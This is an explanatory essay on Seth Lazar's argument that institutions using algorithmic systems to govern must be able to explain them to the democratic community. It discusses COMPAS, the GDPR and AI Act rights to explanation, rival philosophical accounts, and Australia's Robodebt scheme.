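# Seth Lazar on the democratic duty to explain algorithmic power

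## The debate over unexplained automated decisions, 2016–2022

Seth Lazar is a philosopher who works on the politics of artificial intelligence. In *Legitimacy, Authority, and Democratic Duties of Explanation* (2022), written at the Australian National University and published in final form in 2024, he argues that whoever uses computational systems to govern people must be able to explain those systems to the community they govern. The debate he entered was mostly about the narrower question of what an institution owes an individual it has rejected or penalised with the help of software.

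By 2016, banks, employers and courts were already using software to score loan applicants, sort job candidates and estimate which defendants would reoffend. Often neither the decision subject (the person the decision was about) nor the official who delivered the decision could explain how it had been reached.

### Secrecy, complexity and inscrutability

The best-known case is COMPAS, a program that estimates how likely a defendant is to commit another crime. American courts use its scores to help decide who stays in jail before trial. In May 2016 the news organisation ProPublica published an investigation in which Julia Angwin and colleagues charged that the scores were biased against Black people. Outsiders could not inspect the program directly because its maker, Northpointe, treats the algorithm as its intellectual property.

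Lazar uses "opacity" to mean the opposite of explainability. Drawing on earlier work by Jenna Burrell and by Andrew Selbst and Solon Barocas, he traces it to secrecy, complexity and inscrutability. He uses COMPAS to illustrate only secrecy, but a slight variation on the case illustrates the other two.

Even if Northpointe published all its code, a defendant's detention would still result from a whole decision system, which includes the records officials enter, the past cases behind the score, the company's view of what makes a prediction fair, the cut-off for "high risk" and the weight a judge gives to the label. Each part might be understandable while the whole remained too large for any one person to grasp. Lazar's example of complexity is GPT-4, the language model that OpenAI released in 2023 with a technical paper of about 100 pages and another 60 pages on risks. Any effect of that model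 might come from the training data, one of several rounds of training or the filters around the finished product. Software can run well even when nobody understands it, so engineers have little reason to stop adding parts.

If the score came from machine learning, in which a program derives its own predictive model from past cases, even a short and fully public description of the procedure might leave the result inscrutable. The model may weigh relations among a very large number of variables. A small change in one variable can change the prediction sharply, and a factor that counts against one person can count in favour of another. Researchers can describe in general how such models learn, but for a particular model they often know only that it performs well.

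A court order can end secrecy, and a patient investigator with enough documents can make progress in understanding a complex system. If a model is inscrutable, the remedy is either a technique that extracts explanations from it or a decision not to use it.

### Explaining one refusal

Two such techniques dominate the discussion, and a simple credit score can illustrate both. In this example, a bank gives every applicant 500 points, adds 3 for each thousand euros of yearly income, subtracts 2 for each thousand euros of debt and adds 5 for each year at the current address. It lends to anyone who scores at least 550. An applicant earns 30,000 euros a year, owes 40,000 and moved two years ago. Her score is 500 + 90 − 80 + 10 = 520, so the bank refuses her a loan.

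A counterfactual explanation is a statement of which inputs would have had to differ for the outcome to differ. The applicant would have got the loan with an income of 40,000 euros. She would also have got it with debts of 25,000, or after eight years at the same address, or with an income of 34,000 and debts of 31,000. Sandra Wachter, Brent Mittelstadt and Chris Russell proposed explanations of this kind in 2017, partly because a company can give them without publishing its model. The applicant gets something she can act on. But several counterfactuals are true at once and the bank picks which to report, so an applicant who hears only about her address learns nothing about her debts. (The political theorist Zeynep Pamuk is among those who have since criticised this form of explanation.)

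Feature attribution instead divides the gap between the applicant's score and some reference score among the inputs. If the bank's average applicant scores 584, the gap is 64 points:

| Input | This applicant | Average applicant | Points per unit | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income (thousand euros) | 30 | 38 | +3 | −24 |
| Debt (thousand euros) | 40 | 30 | −2 | −20 |
| Years at address | 2 | 6 | +5 | −20 |

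How much each factor contributes to the gap depends on whom she is compared with. If it is a borrower who only just qualifies, with the same income, debts of 30,000 euros and four years at one address, the gap shrinks to 30 points. Debt now accounts for 20 of those points, time at one address for 10 and income for none, although the bank's rule has not changed.

Interactions between inputs make it harder to work out the effect of each one. Suppose the bank also deducts 20 points from anyone who both earns less than 35,000 euros and owes more than 35,000. Raising the applicant's income to the average would remove the penalty, and so would reducing her debts, so the 20 points are attributed to whichever is changed first. A common method, which borrows the Shapley value from game theory, averages over every possible order and so assigns 10 points to each. This is reasonable but still a convention,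 and a model derived by machine learning may contain a great many such interactions.

Either technique can show the applicant that a recent move lowered her score, but not why the bank counts addresses at all, who chose 550, or how the rule treats people who move often because they rent.

### The right to explanation in European law

Whether people could demand an explanation of an automated decision was disputed in Europe for almost a decade. The European Union's 2016 General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) restricts decisions based solely on automated processing that have legal or similarly significant effects on a person. Where a contract or the person's consent permits such a decision, Article 22(3) requires safeguards that include at least the right to human intervention, to express a view and to contest the outcome. The article does not mention explanation, although Recital 71, in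 the preamble, does. Other articles entitle people to "meaningful information about the logic involved".

In 2016, Bryce Goodman and Seth Flaxman interpreted these provisions as creating a right to explanation. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Luciano Floridi replied that no such right existed, because a recital is not binding by itself and, as they read the binding articles, a company could comply by describing its system in general terms.

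The question reached the EU's highest court, the Court of Justice of the European Union, in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025). A mobile operator had refused a contract worth 10 euros a month to a customer, called "CK" in the judgment, because an automated assessment by the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet Austria rated her a bad risk. The Austrian data protection authority ordered the agency to explain the logic of the assessment. The agency claimed trade secrecy and lost in 2019, but still supplied no further information. When CK sought enforcement, a court in Vienna found clear signs that the information she had was false, since the score the agency had sent her showed very good credit standing.

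The Court of Justice held that the GDPR gives a person in CK's position "a genuine right to an explanation", covering how the mechanism worked and what result it produced. Its main reason was that people who do not understand a decision cannot effectively contest it, so the rights in Article 22(3) would fail to protect them. The agency therefore has to describe, in terms CK can follow, the procedure and principles it actually applied to her data.

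An expert appointed by the Vienna court had wanted her to receive the mathematical formula, her value on each factor and a list of scores from the surrounding year so that she could check her own. But the Court of Justice found that neither a complex formula nor an account of every step would be concise and intelligible enough. Its press release, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), suggests that it could be appropriate to tell people how far different personal data would have changed the result. This is a counterfactual explanation, although the press release does not use that term. A company that invokes trade secrets must show the material to the supervisory authority or a court, which then weighs the interests on both sides.

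Wachter and her co-authors were right that Article 22(3) itself does not mention explanation, but Goodman and Flaxman's conclusion has prevailed. The right that emerged belongs to the individual data subject and is meant to help her challenge a decision about herself.

The AI Act, the EU's general law on artificial intelligence, also gives individuals a right to an explanation. *Article 86*, as published by the European Commission's AI Act Service Desk, lets people obtain one from an organisation that makes a decision about them based on output from a high-risk AI system. The right covers most of the systems in the Act's Annex III, a list that includes credit scoring and recruitment. The decision must have legal or similarly significant effects, and the person must consider that it harms their health, safety or fundamental rights. The organisation must explain the system's role and the main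 elements of the decision. The decision need not be fully automated, so the right still applies when a human official signs it. Article 86 applies only where other EU law does not already provide the same right.

Article 86 has formally applied since 2 August 2026. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), an amending regulation that entered into force that July, postponed many duties concerning Annex III systems to 2 December 2027. But it postponed only the first three sections of the Act's Chapter III, and Article 86 is in Chapter IX.

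The practical position in December 2026 is less clear. The postponed sections include the rules that determine which systems count as high-risk. Another provision largely exempts systems put on the market before the chapter takes effect, unless their design later changes significantly, although systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030. An applicant refused by a bank today could cite Article 86, and the bank could answer that no system is yet legally classed as high-risk. It is unclear from the amended text who would be right.

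### Explanation as a claim of the individual

The legal dispute was about what European legislators had enacted, but philosophers asked whether people ought to have a right to explanation anywhere, and on what ground. Vredenburgh (2022) gave the fullest answer in *The Right to Explanation*. One of her cases is IMPACT, a model that Washington, D.C., introduced in 2009 to evaluate its schoolteachers. The model was complex and proprietary, and teachers who lost their jobs could find nobody to tell them why.

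Vredenburgh follows the philosopher T. M. Scanlon in treating rights as limits on the discretion of decision-makers. To establish a right, she has to show that it protects a weighty and widespread interest under threat, that it does so better than the alternatives, and that the burden it imposes is tolerable. The interest she has in mind is "informed self-advocacy", a cluster of abilities to represent one's interests to those who make the rules, to plan one's conduct around the rules, and to hold decision-makers to account for mistakes or unfairness. For example, a teacher who does not know how the model scores her cannot improve her score or show that it is wrong.

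The interest becomes weighty in hierarchical institutions that people cannot reasonably avoid, such as the courts, or employers and lenders who control goods that people need. Vredenburgh argues that decisions in these institutions are neither fair nor legitimate if the people subject to them cannot make an informed case for themselves. Decision-makers therefore owe the individual an explanation of how the rules produce outcomes and what reasons support them. The argument also applies to decisions made without computers. Vredenburgh opens with Josef K., the defendant in Kafka's *The Trial*, whom a human bureaucracy executes without ever telling him the charge.

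Her first ability, representation, already extends beyond the single case, since it includes a say in what the rules should be. But the right still belongs to someone who is subject to the institution and is looking after their own interests and values. It is much less clear what a Washington resident with no connection to the schools could demand to know about IMPACT.

Binns (2017), in *Algorithmic Accountability and Public Reason*, considers when people who are given reasons for a decision have to accept them. He describes accountability as a sequence in which a bank refuses a loan, the customer demands a justification, the bank gives one, and the customer accepts or rejects it, with some sanction possible if the justification is inadequate. But the two sides may disagree about what counts as adequate. Online lenders had begun to look at how quickly applicants scrolled through a website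 and whether they used capital letters correctly. A lender may think a proven correlation is reason enough, while an applicant may think it absurd, or unfair, to judge her by the habits of other people. If the lender's standards always prevail, accountability becomes a formality, and if the applicant's do, anyone can veto even a careful and accurate system.

Binns's solution is public reason, the idea in political philosophy that those who impose rules on others must justify them on grounds that all reasonable people could accept, whatever their wider beliefs. The bank still owes its account to the decision subject, but whether the account is good no longer depends on either party's private convictions. This is a step towards involving the public, but only as a standard for judging the account. Binns does not give the bank's other customers, or people who never applied, a claim to hear the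 justification themselves.

Jocelyn Maclure also argued from public reason, in 2021, and drew a stronger conclusion. He held that organisations that automate decisions affecting people's wellbeing, rights or opportunities should have a legal duty to show that they can explain and justify those decisions to the people affected. He was answering a common defence of opaque systems, that human minds are opaque too and we still let judges decide cases. Maclure replied that institutions make up for the limits of individual minds by requiring judges and officials to state reasons that others can examine and contest, whatever their actual thought processes. When the operators of a machine-learning model cannot produce such reasons, that safeguard is missing. The reply works best for courts and public agencies, where duties to give reasons are familiar, and less well for private decisions, many of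 which never came with stated reasons.

Ludvig Beckman, Jonas Hultin Rosenberg and Karim Jebari consider only public authority, and their position is the closest of the four to Lazar's. They start from Thomas Christiano's theory of democracy, which holds that institutions must treat citizens as equals and that citizens must be able to see that they are treated this way. An agency or court gets its authority from carrying out what a democratic legislature has decided. Its decisions therefore need accessible reasons that connect the law to the facts of the case.

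Machine learning endangers both requirements. A caseworker who denies a benefit because the claimant resembles people who failed to find work has a statistical ground that may be accurate, but has not shown how the law applies to this claimant. If the model is opaque, nobody can properly inspect even that ground. Beckman and his co-authors say much depends on how officials use the output, whether the earlier procedure rested on accessible reasons, and whether other institutions supply such reasons, and they do not conclude that agencies must give up machine learning.

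On this account, both the person directly affected and other relevant parties must have access to the reasons for a decision. But Beckman and his co-authors consider citizens as people subject to decisions, and set aside what citizens need to know as makers of the law. They also leave out private companies, even those whose systems reach many people.

Lazar thinks Vredenburgh's case for an individual right is excellent and complements his own, which concerns what the wider community has a right to know. The applicant with 520 points can now insist, at least in the EU, on learning what counted against her. Her neighbour has never applied for a loan, so he has no decision to contest. He may still want to know what rules banks and agencies use to sort the people he lives among, and whether anyone had the right to set those rules.

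## The argument from power to publicity, 2021–2024

If Lazar is right, the neighbour does have a claim to answers. Lazar first argued for this in a 2021 talk, *Legitimacy, Authority, and the Political Value of Explanations*, expanded the talk into a preprint of the same title (2022), and then revised the preprint for the chapter that came out in 2024. In its final form the argument runs roughly like this:

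1. Whoever governs people with computational systems has power over them.
2. Power over others is presumptively in tension with negative liberty, relational equality and collective self-determination.
3. Good ends can outweigh these objections, but only procedural legitimacy and proper authority can answer them.
4. Governing power has procedural legitimacy and proper authority only if reasonably competent members of the governed community can determine that it does.
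5. They can determine this only if those who govern can explain the decision systems they use.
6. So whoever governs with computational systems must be able to explain them to the governed community, unless some extremely valuable goal makes it necessary to do without.

The argument relies mostly on its fourth step, the publicity requirement. The fifth step depends on what an explanation has to contain, which is a separate question.

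### Why good ends are not enough

Power here means the ability to shape other people's prospects, options, beliefs or desires when they cannot do the same to you. It grows with the size of its effects, the range of choices it affects and the number of people subject to each person who holds it. COMPAS shows how one person can gain power over many. Previously, no individual could sway bail decisions across many American jurisdictions without going through legislatures or courts. Northpointe's chief executive could do so by telling the engineers to use a different definition of fairness.

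Suppose that A has such power over B, C and D. In *Lecture I* (2024), from a pair of lectures on algorithmic power, Lazar defines negative liberty as protection from wrongful interference and from the risk of it. B, C and D each lose some of this liberty even if A never interferes, because the risk remains. A also stands above the others, so the four do not live as moral equals. If A alone settles the terms on which they live together, the group is not determining its own life. Lazar calls these objections presumptive because power can also serve the same values, for instance by protecting the weak from the strong.

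The values can conflict. MacInnes, in *Algorithms and the justification of power*, a report on a seminar Lazar gave in Toronto, worries about groups that use digital platforms to force conformity on individuals. A community with full control of its platforms might do this more. But an unaccountable ruler is a problem for all three values, so Lazar does not need to rank them to begin his argument.

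In the 2021 handout, Lazar holds that even when a grave threat justifies a government in taking emergency powers, the objections to those powers still stand, though they are outweighed. Outside emergencies, he draws on a principle familiar from the ethics of war, his earlier field, that a good end does not excuse a harm one could have avoided without unreasonable sacrifice. If rulers could achieve the same end while accepting limits and seeking authorisation, the value of that end does not justify their refusing to do so.

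So besides asking what power is for, we have to ask who uses it and how. Lazar's examples show that power can be acceptable in one of these last two respects but not the other. The Facebook Oversight Board, which reviews the company's decisions about content, follows impeccable procedures but lacks authority because it exists only by Facebook's decision. Australia's treatment of asylum seekers has the authority of an elected government behind it but, in his view, lacks legitimacy.

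Some philosophers, including Richard Arneson, think that ruling wisely is enough to give someone the right to rule. Lazar answers that people have good reason to overthrow even a wise and benign dictator, because equality and self-determination matter in themselves. Anyone who does not share this view can reject the argument at its third step.

### The grounds for publicity

Lazar begins with a state that uses its power for good ends but whose citizens have no possible way to find out whether it does so legitimately and with proper authority. It seems to him almost true by definition that such a state lacks both legitimacy and proper authority. Anyone who doubts the publicity requirement will doubt this too, so the case for the requirement has to rest on his more specific grounds.

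The strongest of them is that accountability requires knowledge. Procedural legitimacy includes ways to challenge the powerful after they have acted, and nobody can challenge a breach that nobody can detect. This is hard to deny, but it shows only that someone who can impose sanctions must be able to know about breaches. An auditor with full access might hold an agency to its rules while the public knew only that the auditor was satisfied. Lazar adds that openness is one of the limits a community sets when it grants power. Communities often do set that limit, but the question is whether they must.

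To show that the public itself must be able to know, Lazar turns to relational equality. An agency might treat like cases alike and never exceed its powers, but do all this in secret. He argues that social relations depend partly on how the people in them understand them, so people who cannot tell whether the agency treats them as equals do not stand in a relation of equality to it. But wrongly believing that others look down on you is not enough to destroy equality.

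This ground is the boldest and the easiest to resist. If understanding is only part of what makes a relation equal, secrecy might damage the relation without destroying it. Brinkmann, a later critic, denies that legitimacy has to be knowable. In Lazar's favour, the limits on rulers are supposed to give the governed some power in return, and people gain little power from limits if they cannot see whether rulers observe them. Lazar also says that legitimacy and authority come in degrees, so he could concede that a secret agency has less of both rather than none. But then the "only if" in the fourth step would be too strong.

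The remaining ground is authority. A community that authorises someone to use power makes permissible what would otherwise be wrong, much as a person does by giving consent. Consent has little force when people do not know what they are agreeing to, and authorisation is similarly weak when a community cannot inspect the power it authorises. Consent also has to be public. If you lend a friend your car while you are abroad and tell nobody, then from your neighbour's point of view he has reason to stop the friend from driving off, unless the friend can show him something like the keys. Finally, people can withdraw consent, and a community that wants to withdraw its authorisation has to know whether the authorisation is still in force.

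None of this quite establishes that the public must understand how officials reach decisions. People can knowingly agree to stay in the dark, as when a patient asks her surgeon to spare her the details, and a parliament might knowingly set up a secret agency. In the car example, the neighbour lacks evidence, but Lazar grants that the owner's consent removes the objective reason to intervene. As for withdrawal, voters can dismiss a government without knowing how its software works, though their decision would be uninformed.

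### The litter constables

Lazar also discusses authority through an example in which the residents of a town decide to deputise 1,000 special constables to deal with litter. A computer program picks them at random and notifies each one directly, and nobody keeps a record. The next day, one of them tells you to pick up some litter that you did not drop. If she had real authority, her instruction would give you some reason to comply and bystanders a reason not to interfere. But she cannot back up her claim. Lazar concludes that the town failed to give the constables authority, because authority consists partly in other people's knowledge or reasonable belief that someone has it.

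One might reply that she has authority and merely cannot prove it, just as a police officer who has left her badge at home is still a police officer. Suppose the program had kept a log after all, and it turned up a month later. Most people would say they had learned from the log who had been a constable all along, not that it had made anyone a constable.

The comparison with the officer is not quite fair, since her colleagues can vouch for her and her superiors can dismiss her. Nobody in Lazar's town can tell a constable from an impostor who makes the same speech, and the residents cannot instruct or dismiss people they cannot identify. The impostor is still lying, while the constable is doing what the town asked of her. But the secret selection seems to have given her only permission to act, not the standing to give anyone else a reason to obey or stand aside. If authority means that standing,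 she lacks authority and is not just unable to prove it.

Even so, the case covers less than Lazar needs, because the town has hidden only who holds the office. If the constables had badges and a public register, but an inscrutable program decided which streets they patrolled, everyone would know who they were and who appointed them, and they could easily establish that they were constables. Something might well still be wrong, but the complaint would have to be that residents cannot tell whether the program treats their streets fairly, or, as Lazar also argues, that a community does not fully govern itself through officials whose reasons it cannot understand.

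### What changed between versions

The 2021 handout contains neither the publicity requirement nor the constables. Lazar argued there that explanations reveal whether officials applied the right rules to proper evidence and who had authorised them. He also said that the powerful owe explanations first of all to the public, but did not derive this claim. He derived it in the preprint. If explanations matter because they let people know whether government is legitimate and authorised, then everyone with a claim to such government, which is the whole political community, has a claim to explanations.

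He also changed his mind about whose power he was discussing. In the handout, the powerful must explain their decisions to those "on whose behalf or by whose licence they act". Governments act on the public's behalf, and companies typically act by its licence, meaning the public merely allows them to do business. But almost every business operates by public licence in this sense, and it is hard to believe that a bakery owes the public an explanation of how it hires.

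In the preprint, Lazar still wrote about power in general, with a few exceptions for trust and for decisions that are a person's own to make, such as whom to give presents to. He conceded that procedural standards may not apply to companies acting merely by licence. He put platforms that enforce the law in a new intermediate category because they act on the public's behalf but not in its name.

The 2024 text concerns only high-stakes governing power. This makes most of the exceptions unnecessary, since withholding a gift is not a way of governing, and Lazar no longer has to sort companies by the kind of permission they have. He had hinted at this idea in 2021, when he suggested that a just society would have no Rupert Murdoch but would still need institutions to do what the large platforms do, so the task is to make their power legitimate rather than abolish it.

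In the final version, the community that must be able to determine how others govern it is also specifically a democratic one. This gives a reason why the public should be the one to know, since authority comes from the public. It also means that explanation is never enough by itself, because an unelected government could publish everything about its software and still lack proper authority.

The narrower thesis no longer clearly covers the refused loan, the standard example in the debate. A lender certainly affects the applicant's prospects, but whether it governs her depends on whether we regard credit scoring as a set of norms for a shared institution or as one firm's way of choosing its customers.

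### Do companies govern, and do users consent?

Because Lazar confines his thesis to governing power, a critic can object that technology companies do not govern anyone. In the 2024 chapter, he replies that this would not refute him, because his thesis is that if people use AI systems to govern, they must meet the standards. Many of the highest-stakes uses are by governments. He also thinks that technology companies do govern people.

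For one thing, states rely on companies to enforce the law. Platforms avoid liability for pirated material only if they promptly block it, so they build software to find it, and to be safe they block some lawful material too. Lazar says they are in effect rewriting copyright law without authorisation. This is a strong reply, because deciding who has broken a public law and stopping them is plainly part of governing, whoever does it.

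Legislation leaves much of digital life uncovered, or covers it with laws that nobody enforces. Lazar thinks that only a central authority can remedy problems such as disinformation and surveillance, and that only companies can play that role in the near future. Even if he is right, some of what companies do to fill the gap may not be governing. A platform's choice of which posts to recommend affects millions of people, but so does a newspaper's choice of front page, which isn't usually considered governing.

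In 2021 Lazar dismissed users' agreement to the companies' terms as "junk consent". He later asked whether better-informed consent could answer his argument. He doubts it, partly because one user's consent has drawbacks for others. The data she shares allow a company to draw inferences about people who have shared nothing, and she has no authority to agree on their behalf. Consent also counts only where there is a reasonable alternative, and giving up digital services altogether is too great a sacrifice to be one.

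In the preprint, Lazar replied to the objection that users can switch platforms. He cut the reply from the 2024 text and restored it in *Lecture I*. He argues that agreeing to a badly governed platform is meaningful only if a well-governed one was available. But good governance is expensive, so the badly governed platform would owe its authority to money that its well-governed competitor had spent. In the lecture, he adds that "take it or leave it" offers give users no say in the terms, however many such offers they can choose among.

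That last point is the best, since it would hold even if users could leave a platform without losing anything. It also helps Lazar answer the objection that democratic authorisation should fail for the same reason as individual consent, because nobody has an easy alternative to living under a state either. He can say that voters share control over the terms, while users can only accept or decline them.

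### The algorithmic city

*Lecture I* became the article *Governing the Algorithmic City* (*Philosophy & Public Affairs*, 2025), Lazar's fullest case that platforms govern. The algorithmic city is his name for the network of social relations that run through software such as social media, online markets, search engines and chatbots. To govern is to settle on, implement and, if necessary, enforce the norms that constitute an institution or community. Not all corporate power counts as governing. A company governs its users when it stops them from sharing pirated films, because it is implementing a norm, but not when it shows them targeted advertisements, because it is only trying to influence them.

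Lazar uses a thought experiment to argue that companies can govern even though they cannot send anyone to prison. In Pre-Emptopolis, a virtual world where most inhabitants spend most of their time, software makes every forbidden act impossible. Nobody can assault or rob anybody, so there is no law to obey and no need for punishment. We would still want to know what gave the designers the right to decide which acts were possible.

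Real platforms already do this on a smaller scale. In its Horizons virtual world, Meta surrounds each avatar with a boundary that others cannot cross, rather than telling users not to touch one another's avatars. Lazar also counts the safety training of chatbots as an example, since a company that trains a model to refuse certain requests takes options away from its users.

This kind of control makes publicity harder to secure. Legislators normally have to publish their laws, because people cannot follow rules they do not know. Lazar calls publicity an "accidental virtue" of law, a moral benefit that arises because law would not work without it. Designers who make disobedience impossible do not need to tell anyone what rules they have chosen, so a community that wants publicity has to insist on it.

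Lazar favours regulating platforms, but he doubts that regulation by a democratic state is enough to give them that state's authority. Many of a platform's users live in other countries and have not authorised the state to govern them. He also thinks that people who spend much of their lives on a platform should have a democratic say in it themselves. This qualifies his point about copyright. When a state hands enforcement to a company, the company governs, but it does not necessarily gain the right to govern.

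The philosopher Renée Jørgensen, commenting on the lectures in *Just Governance and the Right to the Algorithmic City* (2023), agrees that design choices are a form of governing. But she thinks Lazar exaggerates the contrast between design and law. Some acts exist only because the law recognises them, and legislators can make those acts impossible without needing publicity or obedience. She points out that American women were not eligible for credit in their own name until 1974, and that the Italian city of Padua has removed non-biological mothers in same-sex couples from their children's birth certificates.

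People evade controls on speech online much as they do in the street. When protesters in China held up blank sheets of paper, their supporters got past the online censors with long posts that repeated the characters for "good" and "yes".

If Jørgensen is right, law does not automatically provide publicity either, and much ordinary legislation needs the same scrutiny as software. Lazar could accept this, since he said in 2021 that his points held for all authorities, automatic or not. Her other criticism is harder for him to accept. Instead of asking what gives those who hold power the right to it, as Lazar does, she would start from the people subject to power and ask which options they need to avoid oppression, because the habits and systems that constrain them often have no one in charge. A duty to explain needs someone to bear it, so Lazar's argument does not cover this kind of power.

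Her comments will appear in Lazar's book *The Algorithmic City* with the lectures, comments by Marion Fourcade, Arvind Narayanan and Joshua Cohen, and a reply by Lazar. Johns Hopkins University, his new employer, gives the publication date as 2026. In his June 2026 CV, Lazar still lists the book as in preparation, with the final manuscript submitted to Oxford University Press.

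## What must be explained, and to whom

Whether an explanation is good depends on who wants it and why. Lazar gives the example of a Lego model of Hogwarts. Someone who wants to build the same model needs to know how he put it together, not why he wanted one. So before we can say what an agency must disclose about its software, we must know who will use the information and for what. In the 2024 chapter, Lazar says the main audience is the political community, which needs to judge whether those who govern it do so legitimately and with proper authority.

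### The audience and the standard

Decision subjects have a claim to explanations too, but Lazar puts the community first. Suppose an official detains a man who really is dangerous, on the advice of a program that no law allowed her to use. The man may have a complaint about due process, but he can hardly object to the result. Everyone else can object that the official is using a power they never gave her. This shows that the community has a complaint of its own, but not that it outweighs the man's, since he is the one who suffers from any mistake in the procedure.

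Because the duty is to the community, an agency has to be able to explain its decisions if called on, but it doesn't have to explain every one. It can also meet the duty by supplying the material others would need to work out an explanation. Either way, it has to prepare by keeping records. If it has no record of which model it was using last year, it can't meet a demand to explain the decisions it made then.

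Explaining the decision system often makes more sense than explaining a single result. Lazar says the choice depends on what is at stake for each person and on what is feasible. A platform's demotion of one person's post matters little, but its ranking of everyone's posts can shape public debate, so explaining the ranking is more urgent.

The explanation must be good enough for a reasonably competent citizen. Lazar does not expect agencies to tailor it to each person's abilities, because citizens have to make some effort themselves. The citizen needs to understand only enough to judge legitimacy and authority. Lazar does not say how much help she may have. No system as complex as GPT-4 is likely to meet the standard if she must work alone. Help from journalists, academics and auditors would make the standard realistic, but she would have to trust them. Lazar probably expects her to have help,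 since he allows agencies to supply the material for an explanation instead of the explanation itself.

### What the explanation has to show

Lazar goes through the elements of procedural legitimacy and proper authority and asks what people would need to know to check each of them. His answers come to roughly this:

| Standard | Element | What the explanation must show |
|---|---|---|
| Legitimacy | Rules | Which rules the system applies, and whether anyone altered them to suit the software |
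| Legitimacy | Evidence | Which data the system uses and learned from, and whether they are appropriate for this decision |
| Legitimacy | Like treatment | Whether people who differ only in an irrelevant respect, such as race, get the same result |
| Legitimacy | Robustness | Whether a slight change in the data, or a different but equally good model, would have reversed the result |
| Legitimacy | Right reasons | Which features produce the result, and whether the system treats a correlation as a cause |
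| Legitimacy | Human responsibility | What each of the people involved contributed to the outcome |
| Authority | Chain of authorisation | Who made the decision, who authorised them, and so on back to the public |
| Authority | Value judgements | Which debatable choices the designers made on the public's behalf |

The row on evidence draws on criminal trials, where courts exclude some relevant evidence. Lazar thinks a person's browsing history should not affect her credit score, however well it predicts repayment. He also objects to the facial recognition company Clearview AI, which trained its model on photographs taken from the internet without permission.

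Robustness matters because a system can be right by luck. If a trivial change in the data would have sent an innocent person to jail, she was at risk even though she went free.

To explain why a community should care about reasons as well as results, Lazar imagines someone who makes every decision by horoscope and happens to do very well. This person seems less self-determining than someone who makes the same choices and understands why they are right. A community whose officials follow a model that nobody understands is in a similar position. The analogy is partly persuasive, but people also follow expert advice they don't understand, and we don't usually think this makes them much less free. Lazar claims only that relying on opaque processes leaves a community less self-determining than it could be.

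### Where technical methods are still needed

Little of this requires an account of what happens inside a model. Laws, contracts, emails and design documents can show which rules an agency meant to apply, who chose them and who gave permission. A list of data sources can show what a model was trained on. To check whether a model treats like cases alike, an investigator can change the race on a file and see whether the result changes. This test can reveal discrimination but cannot rule it out. Lazar admits that software can infer race from other details, and that race affects so much of a person's life that it may make no sense to change it alone.

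Testing robustness takes more technical work. Testers have to run the system many times on slightly different data, and engineers have to train rival models to find out whether an equally accurate one would have treated some people differently. This work requires access and expertise, but they can do it without knowing how any of the models works inside.

The demand for right reasons is the hardest to meet. Lazar wants developers, where possible, to use models that let people identify how much each feature contributed to a result. For an inscrutable model, this means using feature attribution methods, which have a mixed record. *In Defence of Post-hoc Explainability* (Oh, 2024) cites a proof that widely used attribution methods can do no better than random guessing at inferring how a neural network behaves, and research in which many popular methods gave unstable explanations. Oh defends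 using such methods in science because an imperfect explanation can still suggest a testable hypothesis, for example about a disease.

That defence is less useful to a government agency, because the public wants to know why the model gave its answer, which a discovery about the world would not explain. The agency could test narrower questions directly, such as whether a different postcode changes the result. It could also use a model simple enough to read, like the bank's points system. Lazar wrote in 2023 that the explanations he asks for were already technically feasible. This is plausible for most of the explanations in the table, but doubtful for explaining why a large neural network gave its answer.

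### Robodebt

Lazar's main example of a system with a hidden rule is Robodebt, which Australia's Department of Human Services used from 2015 to 2019 to recover welfare payments. The software was not inscrutable. It took a person's pay from tax records, spread it evenly over the period her employer had reported, and compared the average with the income she had reported each fortnight. If the average was higher and she did not explain the difference, the department could demand money back.

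Suppose a woman earns A$2,000 a fortnight for half the year, loses her job, and lives on benefits for the remaining 13 fortnights, during which she correctly reports no income. Her pay for the year is A$26,000. If her employer listed the whole year as her period of work, the software assigns her A$1,000 in each of the 26 fortnights. She appears to have hidden A$13,000 while on benefits.

In the resulting class action, *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (No 2)*, Federal Court judge Murphy (2021) found that the government had unlawfully claimed at least A$1.763 billion from about 433,000 people and collected about A$751 million of it.

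Lazar says the case revealed that the software used an averaging rule "explicitly deemed unconstitutional in the 1990s", but the official findings do not support this. According to the Attorney-General's Department's *Summary of the Robodebt Royal Commission report* (2023), the inquiry found that averaging was not unlawful in itself, as the Social Security Act 1991 permitted it in limited circumstances. Before Robodebt, officials seldom used it, and usually had the recipient's agreement and other evidence that her income was regular. Robodebt's fault was to treat an average as enough to prove a debt, when the Act generally based benefits on actual fortnightly income. The court's declarations rest on the same Act, not on the constitution. Government lawyers gave the crucial advice in 2014, not in the 1990s, warning that debts calculated by averaging might not be consistent with the legislation.

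The correction supports Lazar's argument. Because averaging was sometimes acceptable, people could not tell from the name of the rule alone that something was wrong. They needed to know how the department had adapted the practice for automatic use, which is part of what Lazar says an explanation of the rules must show.

Robodebt also does badly on the rest of the table. According to the Royal Commission's overview, much of which the law blog barnoldlaw (2023) reproduces in *RoboDebt Royal Commission Findings*, a mismatch with tax records before Robodebt prompted an official to review the file, and officials reviewed about 20,000 files a year. Under Robodebt, the tax records became the main evidence of income, and the department could act on them without confirmation from the employer or the recipient. The department's own analysis in 2014 had found that just over 95% of debts calculated by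 averaging differed from the amounts staff worked out by hand.

Results also depended on things that had nothing to do with what a person owed. If the employer in the example had dated the job correctly, the software would have found no income in the second half of the year. Two people with identical earnings could get different results because one still had her payslips and the other's employer had gone out of business. The department asked about wages from up to five years earlier, although its website had told people to keep payslips for only six months. It also treated a failure to reply as grounds for a debt, even when its letter might have gone to an old address. In the 2015 pilots, only about 40% of people had made contact.

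The department also added a 10% penalty to debts, assuming that the person had failed to report a change in income. A discrepancy in the records justified asking questions, but not concluding that anyone had broken the law.

It took much longer to establish who was responsible. In 2021 Murphy saw little evidence that ministers or senior officials had known the scheme was unlawful, and thought a blunder more likely than a conspiracy. The Royal Commission then found new evidence, and the victims added a claim of misfeasance in public office. In June 2026 Beach approved a new settlement that included A$475 million in compensation (*Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (Robodebt settlement)*, 2026). The 2021 settlement was about A$112 million.

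The National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford* (2026) found that two officials had engaged in serious corrupt conduct. One had intentionally misled another department while officials were preparing the proposal for cabinet, and the other had misled the Commonwealth Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about government. The commission cleared four other people of corrupt conduct. No technique for explaining software could have replaced the questioning of witnesses and reading of documents that led to these findings.

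Cabinet had approved the scheme, so its authorisation looked sound from outside. But the proposal did not mention averaging and stated that officials would not change how they assessed income. Ministers who relied on it did not know what they were authorising, and the government never asked parliament for the legal change that officials had said was necessary.

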